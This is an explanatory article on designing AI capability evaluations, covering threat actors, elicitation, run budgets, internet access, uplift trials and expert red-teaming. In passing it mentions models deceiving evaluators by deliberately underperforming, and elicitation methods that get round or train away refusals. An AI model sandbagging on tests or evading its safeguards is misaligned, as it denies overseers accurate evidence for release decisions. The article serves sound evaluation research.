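# Design choices in AI capability evaluations: format, modality, scope, time and attempts

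## Capability evaluations and the settings their builders choose

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, or what people can do with its help, under stated conditions. The capability may be harmless, such as answering graduate-level science questions, or dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and specialist companies run them as outside evaluators. A developer may use the results to decide whether to release a model, and a regulator may use them to decide whether access to it needs tighter control. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing the model's large increase in capabilities. Buyers use the results too. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments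 on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, includes business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports.

A score is only indirect evidence of a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system is capable of a task if it would reliably succeed when it tried. A system can therefore fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the test gave it too little time, the wrong tools or confusing instructions. The score alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart, so interpreting it depends heavily on the test's settings.

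Most of these tests evaluate a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and that takes in text and produces more. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent is a model that works in a loop, uses tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and chooses its own next step. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, acknowledges that usage varies. The guide, which nine countries and the European Union produced, uses "evaluation" to mean a set of tasks, while other writers call that a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the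 whole activity of testing.

### Four decisions before design

Before writing any task, a builder has to know what the result is for. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) break this preparation into four steps: identify the decision, model the threat, pick out the critical capability and set a threshold. They worked at Pattern Labs, an AI security company now called Irregular, and their paper develops the company's three-part 2024 series, *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*. They offer the steps as practitioners' advice and leave experimental validation to later work. They warn that a test that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a harmful release, while a test that is too strict can hold back a useful model and weaken the trust evaluators need when a real danger appears.

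They illustrate the steps with a decision maker who must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system and worries that it could help software developers without security expertise to attack critical infrastructure. Choices at this early stage include whether the evaluation will be the only basis for the decision, and whether experts will interpret the results or an automatic system will turn them into a verdict. An automatic verdict needs a clean cut-off, whereas experts can take partial successes into account. In the example, experts read the results, and the decision maker cares only about the coming year and about infrastructure within one jurisdiction.

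A threat model describes who might cause which harm with an AI model, and by what route. Gekker and colleagues narrow it into risk scenarios, which add details such as the class of target and the time frame. The limits of the decision rule out some scenarios. For example, if the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to model an attack on one. The example then narrows to insiders, meaning developers whom the infrastructure companies employ.

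That choice determines which capabilities are critical. Gekker and colleagues look for skills that would make a decisive difference to an attacker because they are bottlenecks, are the hardest part of the work, or allow an attack to scale. An inside developer can already program and knows the basics of the infrastructure. The developer would also probably act from within the company's network and has little need for external reconnaissance, the gathering of information about a target from outside. Testing a model on any of these skills would reveal little about the added danger. But the developer may lack the ability to carry out an attack, so Gekker and colleagues settle on lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others in the same network while keeping the ability to run malicious code.

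The last step is to set the capability threshold, the level at which the decision changes. In the example, it is the ability to generate code that, 10% of the time, moves through the network and causes damage, such as wiping a server. The evaluators could test this against the security products that infrastructure companies in that jurisdiction must use. Gekker and colleagues say a threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure and correspond closely to the threat model, and that experts should be able to agree on whether a result exceeds it. They put the most weight on agreement, because a dispute during design does far less damage than one after the results are in. For the same reason, they prefer to state thresholds in terms of capability rather than risk. The link between a capability and the resulting risk is complicated, and Irregular advises builders to work it out before they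 design the test.

The 10% figure is a working assumption, not derived from an estimate of harm. The example shows how each decision constrains the next, but a real decision maker would have to justify the figure.

### The adjustable parameters

After setting the threshold, the builder chooses the form of the test. Gekker and colleagues list seven parameters, and four of them most affect what the test measures.

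*Evaluation type* is the general format of the test. The main choice is between a human uplift trial, which compares people who have access to the AI with people who do not, and an autonomous test, in which the AI works without human help. Some fields also have their own formats. In cybersecurity, a builder can use multiple-choice questions or capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. The company Irregular adds simulated networks and tests of social engineering, writing attack tools and evading security software. It considers question-and-answer tests useful for checking knowledge and refusals, but usually insufficient for measuring offensive skill.

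*Modality* is the form of a system's inputs and outputs: text, images, or actions in the digital or physical world. Each form draws on different abilities and has different implications for risk, so Gekker and colleagues expect most forms to need separate evaluations. *Capability scope* ranges from one narrow skill to a complete cyber operation, and they usually recommend a mixture of scopes.

*Technical constraints unrelated to the subject matter* include a time limit or a limit on the number of answers. A builder can use them to make a task harder without changing its topic, or to reproduce conditions that a real attacker would face. A constraint may serve one purpose but not the other. For example, a one-hour limit may make a test as hard as the builder wants while poorly representing the conditions of an insider who has months.

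The other parameters are distractors, randomised details and upkeep. Distractors are misleading details that make a task harder for a language model. Randomised details help show whether a success depended on memory or accident. Upkeep is the cost of running the evaluation and keeping it current.

### Task constraints and run settings

Gekker and colleagues deliberately leave the number of runs per evaluation off the list, along with caps on messages or tool calls for language models. They treat these settings as part of the wider risk assessment rather than the design of a specific evaluation. In 2024, Irregular had described the settings as "tunable parameters in the evaluatee", where the evaluatee is the system under test. On this view, a time limit or an answer limit is part of the task, while the number of runs and the message cap are part of how an evaluator operates the system.

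An answer limit is easy to confuse with a number of runs. The answer limit caps how many submissions an agent may make while it works on a task. The number of runs is how many times the agent attempts the task from a fresh start.

One practical reason for the division is that a builder writes a task once, and many evaluators then run many systems on it with different budgets. A deadline that represents a real constraint, such as the hours before a security team notices an intrusion, applies to every system, but a cap on tool calls may reflect only one evaluator's budget.

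Both kinds of limit can stop a run before the system has finished, and the failure looks the same in the score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared published benchmarks at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Some benchmarks limited working time and others limited the number of turns, so the researchers converted the limits into approximate token budgets. The 3.3-hour limit on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, came to about 7.3 million tokens, and the 250-turn limit on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, came to about 16 million. Under Gekker and colleagues' scheme, the time limit is a task constraint and the turn limit is a run setting, but both restrict how much work the model can do.

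The size of the budget can change the result considerably. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, and found that scores rose by an average of about 12 percentage points when they raised the budget from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million. AISI therefore describes capability as a curve over computing effort. A score that is still rising when the evaluation stops is a lower bound on what the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat such choices as part of the evaluation's design and report them.

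The threshold in the infrastructure example leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent. An evaluator who runs it five times has a 59% chance of seeing no success (0.9⁵). An attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A threshold of "10% of the time" therefore has no definite meaning until someone states how many attempts the evaluator makes and how many the attacker could make.

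More recent guidance keeps the terms of this division but drops the exclusion. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes task settings, which govern how a model receives an item and may solve it, from inference settings, which influence how the model generates its output. It includes decisions about both in the evaluation protocol, its term for the full set of operational procedures. How far to standardise the settings depends on the purpose. An evaluator comparing two prompts on a given model holds the settings constant, but one trying to find the most a model can do may have to adapt prompts and settings to that model, which is called elicitation. Irregular itself has since supplied AISI with data on one run setting, showing that the cost per success first falls and then rises as the limit on turns increases.

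The distinction is still useful for recording who chose a setting and why. It is a poor reason to leave the run settings out when publishing a score, because readers could not tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a small budget.

### Two other ways of dividing the choices

*Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) proposes seven dimensions: evaluation setting, task type, input source, interaction style, duration, metric type and scoring method. The list covers scoring more fully than Gekker and colleagues' parameters do, but it has no separate dimension for token budgets or repeated runs.

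Its value is clearest when Dow and colleagues apply it to three evaluations of biological threats. The research organisation RAND and the developer OpenAI both had participants work with a model over repeated exchanges, and compared them with participants who had only the internet. Google DeepMind had evaluators give the model single prompts and measured how often problematic answers appeared. Dow and colleagues consider the trials with participants closer to the worry that AI lowers barriers for human attackers, but they suggest that prompting the model directly avoids the noise from differences between people. The results of the three evaluations are not interchangeable.

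Carro and colleagues describe an evaluation by its target, task, evaluated subject, inputs, scoring and analysis. They place token and query limits in the "operational context" of the evaluated subject, along with temperature (a setting that controls randomness in the output) and auxiliary tools. They also attach these limits to the tested system, but they include them in the description of the evaluation and recommend reporting them. They exclude studies that measure how AI assistance affects human subjects, which they class as impact evaluations. A builder who is still deciding whether people should take part will therefore get more help from Gekker and colleagues or from Dow and colleagues.

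### One security task, two specifications

Consider a program that contains a security flaw. Whoever exploits the flaw can read a hidden piece of text, and submitting that text counts as success. Researchers published the flaw last month, after the model's training data ended. The task is hypothetical, but it follows a case that Gekker and colleagues use to show how internet access and training data change the meaning of a success. A builder could specify it in these two ways:

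| Setting | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The model alone, as an agent | Developers without security training, some with the model and some without |
| Internet access | None | Full, for everyone |
| Time or budget | A large token budget | One working day |
| Submissions | One per attempt | Unlimited |
| Repetition | Twenty attempts by the model | One session for each of many developers |
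| Result | Share of attempts that succeed | Difference in success between the two groups |

Version A tests whether the model can discover a flaw it has never seen, while version B tests whether it helps a non-specialist exploit a flaw that is already public. Suppose the model fails all twenty attempts in version A, but in version B developers with the model succeed much more often than those without it. These results are compatible because the model may be unable to find the flaw itself but still be good at locating the published description, explaining it and correcting the developer's code.

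For the decision maker in the infrastructure example, version B is the more relevant test, because an inside developer would normally have internet access and a model's failures in version A would give false comfort. A laboratory worried about AI systems that discover unknown flaws on their own needs version A, because a model could succeed in version B by relying entirely on the published description. Run settings alone can also change what is being tested. If each attempt were capped at twenty messages, version A would test whether the model can find the flaw quickly, and a failure would not show whether it could find the flaw with more time.

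## Deriving the settings from the threat actor

Versions A and B of the security task can give opposite results because they represent different attackers. A threat actor is the person or group whose misuse of a model an evaluation represents. With a detailed enough description of this actor, a builder can derive most of the test's settings.

Developers often describe threat actors too loosely for evaluators to derive settings from them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collected the descriptions in twelve developers' safety policies as of April 2026. The coding company Magic was among the most specific, describing a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. For cyberattacks, Microsoft referred to "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" actors. Cohere, NAVER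 and Nvidia described no actor at all.

Evaluators can't work out a time limit or token budget if the threat actor is described only as "well-resourced". Zhang raises the same problem for repeated attempts. Evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Unless they know how much time and money the actor has, they have little basis for choosing between pass@5 and pass@100.

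### Six attributes and the settings they fix

Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes a threat actor by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. An evaluator picks a tier for every attribute before designing the test, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis plan before seeing their data. For each attribute, the table gives two example tiers and the setting that follows from each.

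| Attribute | A lower tier | A higher tier | Setting it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Basic: prompts a model through existing interfaces | Expert: changes the model's weights | Elicitation effort |
| Prior domain knowledge | Aware: knows the concepts and can follow protocols | Skilled: carries out the work and solves problems independently | Choice of participants, or hints to the model |
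| Organisational capacity | Siloed: one person or a small cluster | Institutional: 100 or more members | Team size and division of labour |
| Operational infrastructure | General: publicly available resources | Dedicated: purpose-built facilities under the actor's control | Tools and test environment |
| Financial capacity | Minimal: under $1,000 | High: $1 million to $10 million | Spending |
| Time horizon | Impulsive: under 24 hours | Sustained: one to six months | Hours and number of sessions |

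Technical sophistication here means skill with AI systems. To represent a Basic actor, an evaluator would use only prompts, including ones that try to get round the model's refusals. An Expert actor can alter the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so the evaluator would also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples, and build a better scaffold.

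The actor's domain knowledge determines whom to recruit for a human uplift trial. It also affects autonomous tests, because a model may fail at a step the actor could do without help. Zhang suggests giving the model hints that stand in for what the actor already knows. In the infrastructure example, the inside developer knows the company's systems, so the evaluator could include a description of the network in the task.

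Organisational capacity matters because a test with one person and one session may understate what a group can do when it divides the work and continues for weeks. Infrastructure is what the actor already controls, while financial capacity is what the actor could still acquire. An evaluator who gives participants a laboratory or a paid software tool is assuming something about the actor's infrastructure, and Zhang recommends stating which infrastructure tier this corresponds to.

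The financial tiers are based on what attackers have spent. Zhang relies mainly on an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Records of more expensive operations are sparse, and Zhang treats the top tier, above $10 million, as preliminary.

The evidence for the time tiers is harder to use. For physical attacks, Zhang takes planning times from 272 terrorism cases, of which about 5% involved less than a day of planning and 98% concluded within three years. For cyberattacks, the figures come from the security company Mandiant and measure how long intruders were inside a network before they were detected, a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that these are different phases of an operation. A two-week limit based on the Mandiant median would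 leave out all the preparation before the break-in.

The length of a study can also distort its result for reasons unrelated to the actor. Participants usually don't know the test environment when they start and must spend time learning it. Zhang warns that a short study may end before they reach their normal working speed, and so understate what a real attacker could do. If participants need three hours to learn the tools, a four-hour study leaves them one hour of productive work, while a forty-hour study leaves them 37. A practice period before the timed study would remove much of the problem.

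Zhang describes two threat actors, either of which a policy might label "moderately capable". One is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone for several months with very little money. The researcher already has the relevant knowledge, so Zhang recommends testing whether the model helps with planning, and recruiting participants with doctorates rather than undergraduates. The other is a criminal group of five with money and some skill with AI, but little knowledge of its targets. For this group, Zhang recommends using several connected sessions and testing whether the model supplies the missing knowledge.

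The profiles also show that evaluators could disagree about which tier an actor belongs in. Zhang places the researcher in the Intermediate tier of technical sophistication, whose members run and control their own models, but describes the researcher as having minimal experience beyond consumer interfaces, which fits the Basic tier. The choice of tier changes the elicitation effort, so two evaluators could agree on a description of the actor and still build different tests. Zhang checked the taxonomy against published criteria for a good taxonomy, but did not test whether different evaluators would assign the same actor to the same tiers.

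### One question and three actors

Suppose a decision maker asks whether a model could help someone take control of a mid-sized company's computer network. The table shows the settings derived for three actors. The tier names come from Zhang, and the other values are illustrative.

| Setting | Lone novice | Skilled criminal group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Basic | Advanced | Expert |
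| Knowledge of security | Uninformed | Skilled | Authoritative |
| Format | Human uplift trial with people who have no security training | Professional security testers working with the model, plus autonomous runs | Autonomous test, with specialists directing the model and reviewing its work |
| Team size | 1 | 6 | 100 or more |
| Elicitation | Ordinary prompts in a consumer chat service | Custom scaffold and prompts that get round refusals | Custom scaffold and fine-tuning, including training to remove refusals |
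| Tools | Laptop and internet | Commercial attack tools, rented servers and internet | Replica of the target network, custom tools and internet |
| Duration | 10 working days | 3 weeks | 6 months |
| Compute per attempt | $20 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Attempts | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Total compute | $200 | $100,000 | $10 million |

The format depends on what the actor lacks. The novice lacks skill, and evaluators can find out whether the model makes up for this only by watching people without that skill use it. A state programme already employs experts, and few evaluators could recruit an equivalent team. Evaluators can instead test the model directly and then ask specialists to judge its marginal risk, meaning how much it would add to what the programme could already do.

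The number of attempts is the compute budget divided by the compute that one attempt uses. An evaluator would lower this number if the actor would run out of time first, or if a failed attempt could alert the target.

Few evaluators could afford the settings in the last column. Zhang asks whether developers should budget for these evaluations as seriously as large companies budget for cybersecurity, and mentions Microsoft's 2021 commitment to spend $20 billion on it over five years. An evaluator with less money can run a smaller version, but should report the result as a lower bound on what a state programme could achieve.

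The results also carry over between actors in only one direction. If novices with ten attempts can take over the network, the criminal group and the state programme almost certainly can too, but the decision maker learns very little about those two from a failure by the novices.

### Internet access as a test case

All three actors in the table have internet access, yet evaluators often test agents without it. Gekker and colleagues cite Phuong and colleagues, who ran dangerous-capability tests in an isolated environment for safety reasons. Isolation keeps an agent with attack tools away from other people's computers. It also stops the agent from looking up the answer, which matters when the task comes from a public competition or uses a published security flaw.

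Gekker and colleagues object that a test without internet access may not represent a realistic risk, because real attackers normally have full access and can use it for many parts of the work. Even the lowest infrastructure tier in Zhang's taxonomy includes the public internet, so an offline test matches none of the actors in the taxonomy.

As with versions A and B, whether looking up the answer should count as a success depends on the threat model. But even an offline test does not guarantee that the model worked out the answer. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that wrote out a command and its correct output, including the hidden text, without ever interacting with the file. The challenge had evidently been in its training data.

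A new task reduces the conflict. If the builder plants an unpublished flaw in otherwise ordinary software, the agent can read documentation and download tools but cannot find the solution online. Gekker and colleagues suggest that a task is new enough if connecting it to a known task is harder than solving it, but they admit this is difficult to establish in practice. Once someone publishes a solution, the agent may also be able to find it online.

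A saved copy of selected web pages keeps the agent contained and lets the builder leave out the solution, but it goes out of date and lacks live services. Where safety and money allow, running the same tasks with and without internet access is the most informative choice. The difference in scores shows how much the internet contributes, and the record of the agent's searches shows whether it looked up the answer or only found useful information.

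### Simulating a limited actor or measuring the maximum

The settings in the novice column hold the model back on purpose, and evaluators disagree about whether a safety test should do this. One approach is to reproduce the limits of a particular actor. The alternative is maximum elicitation, in which the evaluator tries to get the model's best possible performance.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* supports both approaches. The institute aims to test models at the upper limit of their abilities, because better elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. But it also uses elicitation to represent different malicious actors, who vary in their ability to apply the techniques, their expertise in writing prompts and judging outputs, and their access to compute.

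Maximum elicitation can overstate what a given actor could achieve when that actor is unable to judge the model's outputs. One of the institute's techniques is to generate several answers and choose the best. An expert evaluator can recognise the correct answer among twenty, but a novice in biology may not know which one to trust. A score based on the best answer therefore describes a result that the novice could not reliably obtain. The problem is smaller in tasks where success is obvious, as when an attack program either gains access to the target system or does not.

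In guidelines published in March 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recommends looking beyond a particular actor's present abilities and measuring what a model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement. It gives three reasons. Someone may fine-tune the model if its developer releases the weights or a thief steals them. Even without the weights, users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools, and no evaluator can put a reliable upper limit on what they will find. Actively eliciting the model's abilities also makes it harder for a developer to pass by adjusting the model to fail only the test tasks.

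Under METR's method, the evaluator starts with the best available scaffold and tools, then sorts the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them. Refusals and software bugs are "spurious" failures, which the evaluator corrects or counts as successes. Errors in difficult technical reasoning are "real" failures, which remain in the score if a good-faith effort on practice tasks does not remove them. The evaluator also declares that any safety margin is large enough to cover later improvements. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method.

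A simulation of a limited actor can understate the risk even if it describes the actor correctly on the day of the test. The novice in the table can afford ten attempts at $20 each. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the price then falls to $5 and nothing else changes, the same $200 pays for forty attempts and the chance rises to 87%.

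The evaluator may also have misjudged the actor. A supposed novice may have a skilled friend or download a scaffold that an expert published. Such sharing is a particular problem for open-weight models, because one expert can remove a model's refusals and pass the altered version on to people who could not have done it themselves. Zhang emphasises that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, so the test has to cover later attackers too.

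Even maximum elicitation may underestimate a model, because the evaluator can find only the best methods available at the time. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, quotes OpenAI's position that any one-time elicitation is a lower bound. A score can therefore overstate what a novice could do with the model and still understate what the model is capable of.

It makes sense to measure the model's maximum capability first. If the model remains far below the capability threshold with the best elicitation available, simulating an actor with fewer resources is unlikely to change the decision. This holds only if the maximum test includes the help a real actor would provide, because a model that fails alone might succeed with a person who can do the one step it cannot.

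Both tests are worth running when the model reaches the threshold under maximum elicitation. The simulation shows whether the actor of concern can reach it now, and comparing the two results shows what limits that actor. If the main obstacle is the price of computing, the gap between the results will probably close, and the evaluator should set a date for a new test. If the obstacle is access to a specialised laboratory, cheaper computing won't remove it. An evaluator who can run only one test should choose maximum elicitation for an irreversible decision, such as releasing the weights. For deciding which users can access a model that stays on the developer's servers, a simulation of those users may be more useful.

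### Rules on matching misuse actors

The European Union has rules on this choice. The European Commission describes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The legal obligations behind the Code are binding, however, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

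Appendix 3.2, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires developers who sign the Code to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. They must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately performing badly. As part of this, they must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario, and also match how they expect people to use the model, including its scaffold and tools.

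Both requirements include the words "at least", so the actor's ability sets a minimum. A developer who only simulated a novice would not comply, because the duty to use state-of-the-art methods applies however unskilled the actor is. The matching rule matters most when the actor has more resources than evaluators usually spend, as in the state column of the table.

Under Appendix 3.4, the evaluation team must also have enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. That period covers designing, debugging, running and analysing the test, so it does not determine how long a participant or an agent should have for a task.

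Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports on elicitation against Appendix 3.2. It credits practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These practices are signs of effort, but to judge whether five attempts match a misuse actor, a reader also needs to know who the actor is and how many attempts that actor could make.

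Developers have moved towards naming the threat actor in their policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) reports that the early policies shared the aim of eliciting a model's full capabilities. Zhang's survey shows that by April 2026 several developers had tied their elicitation effort to what attackers could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* aims to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", adjusted for the access the company expects to give. Microsoft extrapolates from the resources its evaluators used to those available to threat actors. Meta tries to represent competent and motivated adversaries, and considers their money and access to computing, restricted materials and laboratories.

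Some thresholds do not involve a threat actor. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6-Sol and other earlier models one level lower, at High. A test for the Critical level has no user whose skill or patience it could reproduce, so maximum elicitation is appropriate.

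Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by who a model could help. In version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, the threshold for known types of weapon concerns individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The threshold for novel weapons concerns whether a "well-resourced team" could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities.

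Version 3.1, from April, referred instead to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams"; Anthropic revised the threshold in May. The newer wording is more useful to someone building an evaluation because it puts the actor in Zhang's High financial tier or above and indicates whom to recruit. It gives no figure for hours or attempts, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

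## Choosing between human uplift trials and autonomous tests

A profile of the threat actor suggests whether people or the model should do the work in a test, and that choice also determines what the test estimates. An autonomous test estimates the AI system's success rate with a given scaffold and budget. A human uplift trial estimates the gap in performance between people with the AI and people without it, as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio.

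Luca Righetti of METR, who helped run a large laboratory trial in 2025, wrote in February 2026 that such trials measure the combined effect of a model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it. In that trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, although images might have helped it diagnose failed experiments. A trial's result is also an average, which can hide differences between participants that matter to a decision maker worried about one determined attacker. A 40% success rate, for example, could mean that everyone succeeds two times in five, or that two people in five always succeed and the rest never do.

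### Three results from one task

Suppose an AI system working alone completes a task in 70% of attempts. People with ordinary internet access complete it in 10%, and similar people who also have the AI complete it in 40%.

Access to the AI raises people's success rate from 10% to 40%, an uplift of 30 percentage points, or fourfold. The AI alone scores 70%, so people with access got less out of it than it achieves alone. They may have described the task badly, rejected correct answers or stopped too early. Comparing the AI's 70% with the 10% for people without it shows only that the AI is better at the task than these people are. This comparison cannot give the uplift, because both figures would be the same whether people with the AI scored 10% or 90%.

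Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend measuring at least three conditions: people working with existing tools such as search engines, the AI working alone on the same tasks, and people working with the AI through the interface real users would have. The uplift ratio is the performance of people with the AI divided by that of people without it, U = HAI/H. The synergy ratio divides the performance of people with the AI by that of whichever does better alone, S = HAI/max(H, AI). If S is above 1, people and AI achieve more together than either does separately. In the example, U is 4 and S is 0.57, so there is large uplift but no synergy.

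A trial with only two groups cannot separate uplift from synergy, as these hypothetical cases show:

| AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Uplift ratio | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 40% | 4.0 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 10% | 40% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 40% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 40% | 40% | 1.0 | 0.57 |

Without the AI-alone condition, a trial would give the same result in the first three cases, 10% for people alone and 40% for people with the AI. If the AI alone scores 20%, people contribute a lot to the joint result. If it scores 40%, they may just be copying its answers. If it scores 70%, they are lowering its score, and an attacker who learned to let the agent work alone would do better. Without the people-alone condition, evaluators would see 70% for the AI alone and 40% for people with the AI in both the first and the last case, and could not tell a fourfold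 uplift from none.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio because it has no units, so readers can compare tasks scored in different ways. But a ratio can mislead. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is fourfold, yet adds only 0.3 percentage points. The ratio is also capped on easier tasks. They give 5 as an example of the smallest ratio that matters for safety, but no model could reach it on a task that people alone complete more than 20% of the time. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model makes something newly possible, but in a small trial it could easily be chance. If the true success rate were 10%, all participants in a ten-person control arm would fail 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Evaluators should therefore publish the percentages along with the ratio.

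In the AI-alone condition, the model also needs resources comparable to those given to people. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined a biological design task on which Anthropic had compared its model Claude Mythos 5.1 with human specialists. The reviewers estimated that the specialists had two to ten times as many resources as the model, so the model's score may understate what it can do alone.

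### Absolute, marginal and residual risk

The right comparison depends on which risk the decision maker cares about. Irregular distinguishes three kinds of risk. Absolute risk is the direct risk from the AI system. Marginal risk is the increase over what other technologies and widely available information already allow. Residual risk is the increase that remains if nobody bypasses the system's safeguards.

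A success rate is evidence about absolute risk. In the worked example, the rate is 70% if the AI acts alone and 40% if people of this kind use it. The risk also depends on how many people would try and how much damage they could do.

Measuring marginal risk requires a baseline, which an autonomous test does not have. The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. Suppose people complete a task 10% of the time with only the internet, 30% with an AI model already on the market and 40% with a new one. The new model adds 30 percentage points over the internet alone, but only 10 over the existing model. Zhang points out that evaluators often struggle to establish a shared baseline. Comparing each new model only with the previous one can also miss a large increase that builds up through a series of small ones. A builder with the resources for a third group should include both baselines.

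To measure residual risk, evaluators leave the safeguards on, whichever format they use. In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Without safeguards, the model scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing attack programs. In Fable 5, automatic classifiers detect such requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as the older model on those tasks.

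Refusals complicate the measurement because they are valid failures in a test of residual risk but hide the model's capability in a test of absolute risk. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of one OpenAI model with different safeguards. With the external classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a benchmark on evading DNA suppliers' checks. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

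### Expert red-teaming

Expert red-teaming lies between the two formats. Specialists act as attackers, try to get dangerous help from the model and judge what it gives them. Anthropic used this method for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Its experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model, then rated the uplift from 0 to 4 and the feasibility from 0 to 3. An uplift of 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median uplift rating was 2, meaning that the help saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third rated its uplift 0.

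These ratings are opinions about uplift. No control group attempted the same work without the model, so the exercise cannot estimate how much the model changed anyone's chance of success. Vaccaro and colleagues find that red-team reports rarely include such a baseline. They add that the exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could act on it.

Expert red-teaming also cannot show what a novice would achieve. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who did not carried them forward. The panel had only three chemists, and their ratings differed so much that replacing one of them could alter the overall impression. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls below the threshold for novel weapons, but objects that the judgement may rest on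 fewer than ten experts.

Some exercises ask people to estimate the missing baseline. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days. There is good reason to doubt such estimates because, according to Righetti, the result of the 2025 laboratory trial surprised most domain experts and skilled forecasters.

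Red-teaming remains useful for judgments that an automatic grader cannot make, such as whether a plan is original or would fail at a practical obstacle. It can also help evaluation designers decide which steps to include in a later trial.

### Cost, speed and reuse

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting, and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills. On these figures, a trial is not much more expensive than a benchmark. Righetti considers a shortage of skilled staff, especially in operations, a bigger obstacle than cost. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year.

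Benchmarks have the advantage that evaluators can rerun them on each new model. If a $0.4 million benchmark remains informative for ten releases, building it costs $40,000 per release. Righetti replies that models now beat most biology benchmarks within months. A benchmark that was useful mainly for showing that models fell short of experts loses most of its value once they catch up.

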